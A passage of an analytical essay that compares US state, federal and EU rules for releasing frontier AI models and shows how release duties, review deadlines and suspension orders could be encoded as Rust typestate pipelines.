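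The US laws in force are state laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) covers those that California, New York and Illinois have enacted. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals: Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from three members of the House. None had become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses.

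### A report before release

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. The law doesn't require anyone to approve the report. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, signatories prepare a report on a model's risks for the EU's AI Office before placing the model on the market. They don't need the office's approval to proceed.

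The first version of the FRONTIER Act has the same rule as SB 53. Developers would publish a report on each new model's capabilities, intended uses and risks "before or when deploying" it, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Trahan and Rep. Jay Obernolte introduced the bill with four other members on 23 July, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

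A program can enforce this rule as the `gate` module does, with a `release` function that requires a `PublishedReport` instead of `Evidence`. But the word "when" lets a developer publish the report and release the model in the same minute, so the rule doesn't give outsiders time to read the report and object.

### Orders that expire

The July bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding. The developer could ask for a hearing and then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

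An order can reach a model in any state, and when it ends the model should return to the state it was in before. A type can keep track of this by wrapping the old state in a new one:

```rust
pub struct Suspended<S>(PhantomData<S>);

impl<S> Model<S> {
    pub fn suspend(self) -> Model<Suspended<S>> { self.relabel() }
}

impl<S> Model<Suspended<S>> {
    pub fn resume(self) -> Result<Model<S>, Model<Suspended<S>>> {
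        if order_has_ended(&self.weights) {   // decided at run time
            Ok(self.relabel())
        } else {
            Err(self.relabel())
        }
    }
}
```

An untested model under an order has the type `Model<Suspended<Untested>>`, so `resume` can only return it as untested. The compiler can't check whether the order has ended, because that depends on the date and on whether the Secretary has lifted or renewed the order.

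The warning that leads to an order would often come from an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body with a government licence. Each of the largest developers would have to retain one. If an IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary. Sexton (2026) objects in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that the July bill never requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it is released.

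### A review with a deadline

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law that would require the most capable models to undergo an evaluation by CAISI before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish CAISI's findings and its own response to them.

Congress would also set a deadline for CAISI. If CAISI missed it because of "bandwidth, hardware, personnel, or other constraints", the developer could deploy the model without penalty. OpenAI did not suggest a number of days.

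The blueprint has these transitions:

| From | To | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| `Candidate` | `Submitted` | The developer gives CAISI the model |
| `Submitted` | `Reviewed` | CAISI delivers its findings |
| `Submitted` | `TimedOut` | The deadline passes |
| `Reviewed` | `Released` | The developer releases the model and publishes the findings and its response |
| `TimedOut` | `Released` | The developer releases the model |

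A model moves to `Reviewed` whatever CAISI finds, because the graph has no state for a model that fails. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on the blueprint from the Institute for Security and Technology, compares the arrangement to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.

The move to `TimedOut` differs from every transition in the original pipeline because nobody has to do anything to cause it. In Rust it looks like this:

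```rust
pub enum Progress {
    Finished(Model<Reviewed>),
    Expired(Model<TimedOut>),
    Waiting(Model<Submitted>),
}

impl Model<Submitted> {
    pub fn check_progress(self) -> Progress {
        if findings_received(&self.weights) {
            Progress::Finished(self.relabel())
        } else if SystemTime::now() >= deadline(&self.weights) {
            Progress::Expired(self.relabel())
        } else {
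            Progress::Waiting(self.relabel())
        }
    }
}
```

Typestate can distinguish a reviewed model from one whose review timed out, and restrict what the program does with each. For example, `release` could require a `PublicResponse` for the reviewed model and nothing extra for the one that timed out. But the program has to read a clock at run time to determine whether the deadline has passed.

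The program's record can therefore be out of date. If the deadline passes at midnight and nobody runs `check_progress` until Monday, the model keeps the type `Model<Submitted>` all weekend, even though the law already allows its release. This is harmless because it only delays a release. The same lag would be dangerous for an approval that expires, because the model would keep its approved type after the approval had lapsed.

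The developer also controls its computer's clock and could set it forward. To guard against this, the program could get the time from an outside service that signs its responses. CAISI could prevent disputes by signing a receipt that gives the file's hash and the deadline.

It is less clear when the clock should start. If CAISI receives the weights on 1 March but waits until 20 March for the developer to answer a question, those 19 days arguably shouldn't count. The blueprint's phrase "other constraints" might cover a delay the developer caused. A law could stop the clock while CAISI waited for an answer, and the program would then have to add up the days that counted.

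The deadline also weakens what the types can guarantee. A model can reach `Released` through `TimedOut` without passing through `Reviewed`, but every path to `Released` passes through `Submitted`. The compiler could therefore guarantee that the developer's program had submitted every model it released, but not that CAISI had evaluated any of them.

### CAISI's capacity

The number of models that reached `TimedOut` would depend largely on CAISI's resources. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million, which he considers too small for reliable and systematic assessments, and calls for at least $100 million a year. Khan finds roughly the same figure in an earlier draft bill by Obernolte and Trahan. She expects the main costs to be expert staff, whom AI companies also want to hire, and classified computing facilities, with the tests themselves comparatively cheap to run.

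Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to appropriate that money separately.

Suppose that five developers submit models on the same day, that the deadline is 30 days, and that CAISI can test two models at a time and needs 30 days for each. If every developer releases its model as soon as it may, the results depend on the rule for missed deadlines:

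| If CAISI misses the deadline | Models evaluated before release | Last release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | 2 of 5 | Day 30 |
| CAISI gets one 30-day extension | 4 of 5 | Day 60 |
| The developer must wait | 5 of 5 | Day 90 |

Khan suggests a time-limited extension as an alternative to automatic permission, and here it doubles the number of evaluations. But it only helps with a temporary rush. If five new models arrived every month, CAISI would test two a month with or without the extension. Under the rule that makes developers wait, the queue would grow by three models a month, reaching 36 after a year.

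OpenAI's blueprint would reduce the number of evaluations by covering only the most capable models and setting thresholds for when a later version needs a new evaluation. The duty would also begin only once CAISI had enough expertise and capacity, which Congress would have to judge.

### For and against automatic permission

The growing queue is the main argument for a deadline. An agency without enough staff could block releases indefinitely without finding anything wrong with a model. Sexton, who favours mandatory vetting, points out that companies release frontier models every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide.

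An agency could also delay a model for political reasons. In June 2026 the government issued an export control directive against Anthropic's Fable 5, which in effect suspended access to the model worldwide. Sexton reports that the directive followed another company's discovery of a jailbreak, not a systematic evaluation, and that the administration later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. If officials can stop a release by saying nothing, they don't have to give a reason that a court could examine, but with a deadline they must either act or allow the release.

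Khan accepts that it is legitimate not to want a single government censor between a company and the public. She objects that the blueprint "binds least when capacity is thinnest", since a model ships when the regulator is too busy to look at it. OpenAI's proposal would still hold developers liable for severe harm, but liability would not undo a catastrophe.

Khan's objection is strongest for models that might be very dangerous, and the argument about queues is strongest for routine updates, so a law could treat the two differently. CAISI could run a short screening test on every model in the first week. Models that crossed a threshold would have to wait for the full evaluation, and developers could release the others at the deadline. In the pipeline, a model that crossed the threshold would move to a `Flagged` state with no transition to `TimedOut`.

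If a named official decided late cases instead, a written decision would record a reason, but the law would still need a rule for cases where the official did nothing.

### Approval before release

The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Schiff announced it on 3 December 2026, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A deployment gate could enforce such a rule by requiring a statement signed with the regulator's key. If the regulator never answered, the gate would block the release, unless the law treated silence as approval.

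The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals but criticise the 18-month delay before most of its measures would take effect. If Congress passed the Act in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028.

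The revised FRONTIER Act would also give the government power to block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards. Unlike the July version, it would not override stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

An earlier bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part. Taking part differs from passing, as `Tested` differs from `Safeguarded` in the pipeline. The bill has not become law.

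Anthropic now supports a stricter rule than it once did. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and risk plans before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In June 2026, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments that fail its tests.

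| Text | What must come before release | If nobody answers | Who can stop or reverse a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | A published report, at the latest on release | No answer needed | The law provides for fines only |
| EU code (in force, voluntary) | A risk report for the AI Office | No answer needed | The European Commission, under the AI Act |
| OpenAI's blueprint (proposal) | Submission to CAISI, then its findings or the deadline | The developer may release after the deadline | CAISI can only recommend changes |
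| FRONTIER Act, July version (bill) | A published report, at the latest on release | No answer needed | The Secretary of Commerce, for 45 or 90 days at a time |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Approval | No release, unless the law treats silence as approval | The government can block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government tests | No release, unless the law treats silence as approval | The Secretary of Commerce |

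In every row, the developer itself releases the model, so its own program could contain the required check. People outside the company hold the powers in the last column, and they would need the developer's cooperation or a run-time control to make a suspension take effect.

### What counts as deployment

A rule about what must happen before deployment depends on how it defines "deploy". The July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines it as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". SB 53's definition is nearly the same. Both exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer can send a model to an outside evaluator without deploying it.

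OpenAI might have argued that this exclusion covered GPT-4's trial in India because it shared the model mainly for evaluation, although Bing's users were third parties using the model's answers. A type can't determine whether evaluation was the main purpose.

OpenAI's blueprint would require the evaluation before "public release", a narrower term than deployment. A preview for a few hundred chosen customers might not count as public release, but it would count as deployment under the July bill because each customer is a third party.

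The July bill doesn't count use by a developer's own staff as deployment. It does require a large developer to explain in its safety framework how it decides whether to use a model internally, and to follow that framework. The company's own framework would therefore set the order of steps before staff use. OpenAI already requires a review before internal use. Its blueprint would have outside assessors examine internal deployments periodically, but not before they begin.

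The SAFE AI Act would require tests before either internal or external deployment. A pipeline that followed it would need a government test result for the transition into `StaffUse` as well as the one into `Released`.

The same model can also legally count as deployed twice. The July bill requires a new report after a "substantial modification", which includes offering customers fine-tuning or publishing the weights if the change calls for a new risk assessment. Neither change alters the weights or their hash, so a gate that checked only the hash would accept the old report. The separate approvals for search and fine-tuning in the `evidence` module would work better, because each use needs its own value.

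### Orderings and judgements

A program can enforce many of these duties by blocking a model's release until the developer has published a report, submitted the model to CAISI or received a regulator's signature. It can also count 45 days. The terms that decide when a duty applies, or whether somebody has fulfilled it, are harder to encode. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint uses "severe risk" throughout without defining it, and that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control.

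Under the July bill, IVOs would assess whether developers met its central standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model will bring benefits worth $10 billion and might cause a disaster costing $1,000 billion. If the chance of disaster is one in 1,000, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model is acceptable. If the chance is one in 50, the expected loss is $20 billion and the model isn't acceptable. A program can do the subtraction, but two careful assessors might disagree about the probability by more than a factor of 20. The standard also allows more risk for a more useful model, so a model with benefits of $30 billion would be acceptable even if the chance of disaster were one in 50.

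To make IVOs careful, the bill would require the government to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified turned out not to meet the standard. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer had failed to carry out.
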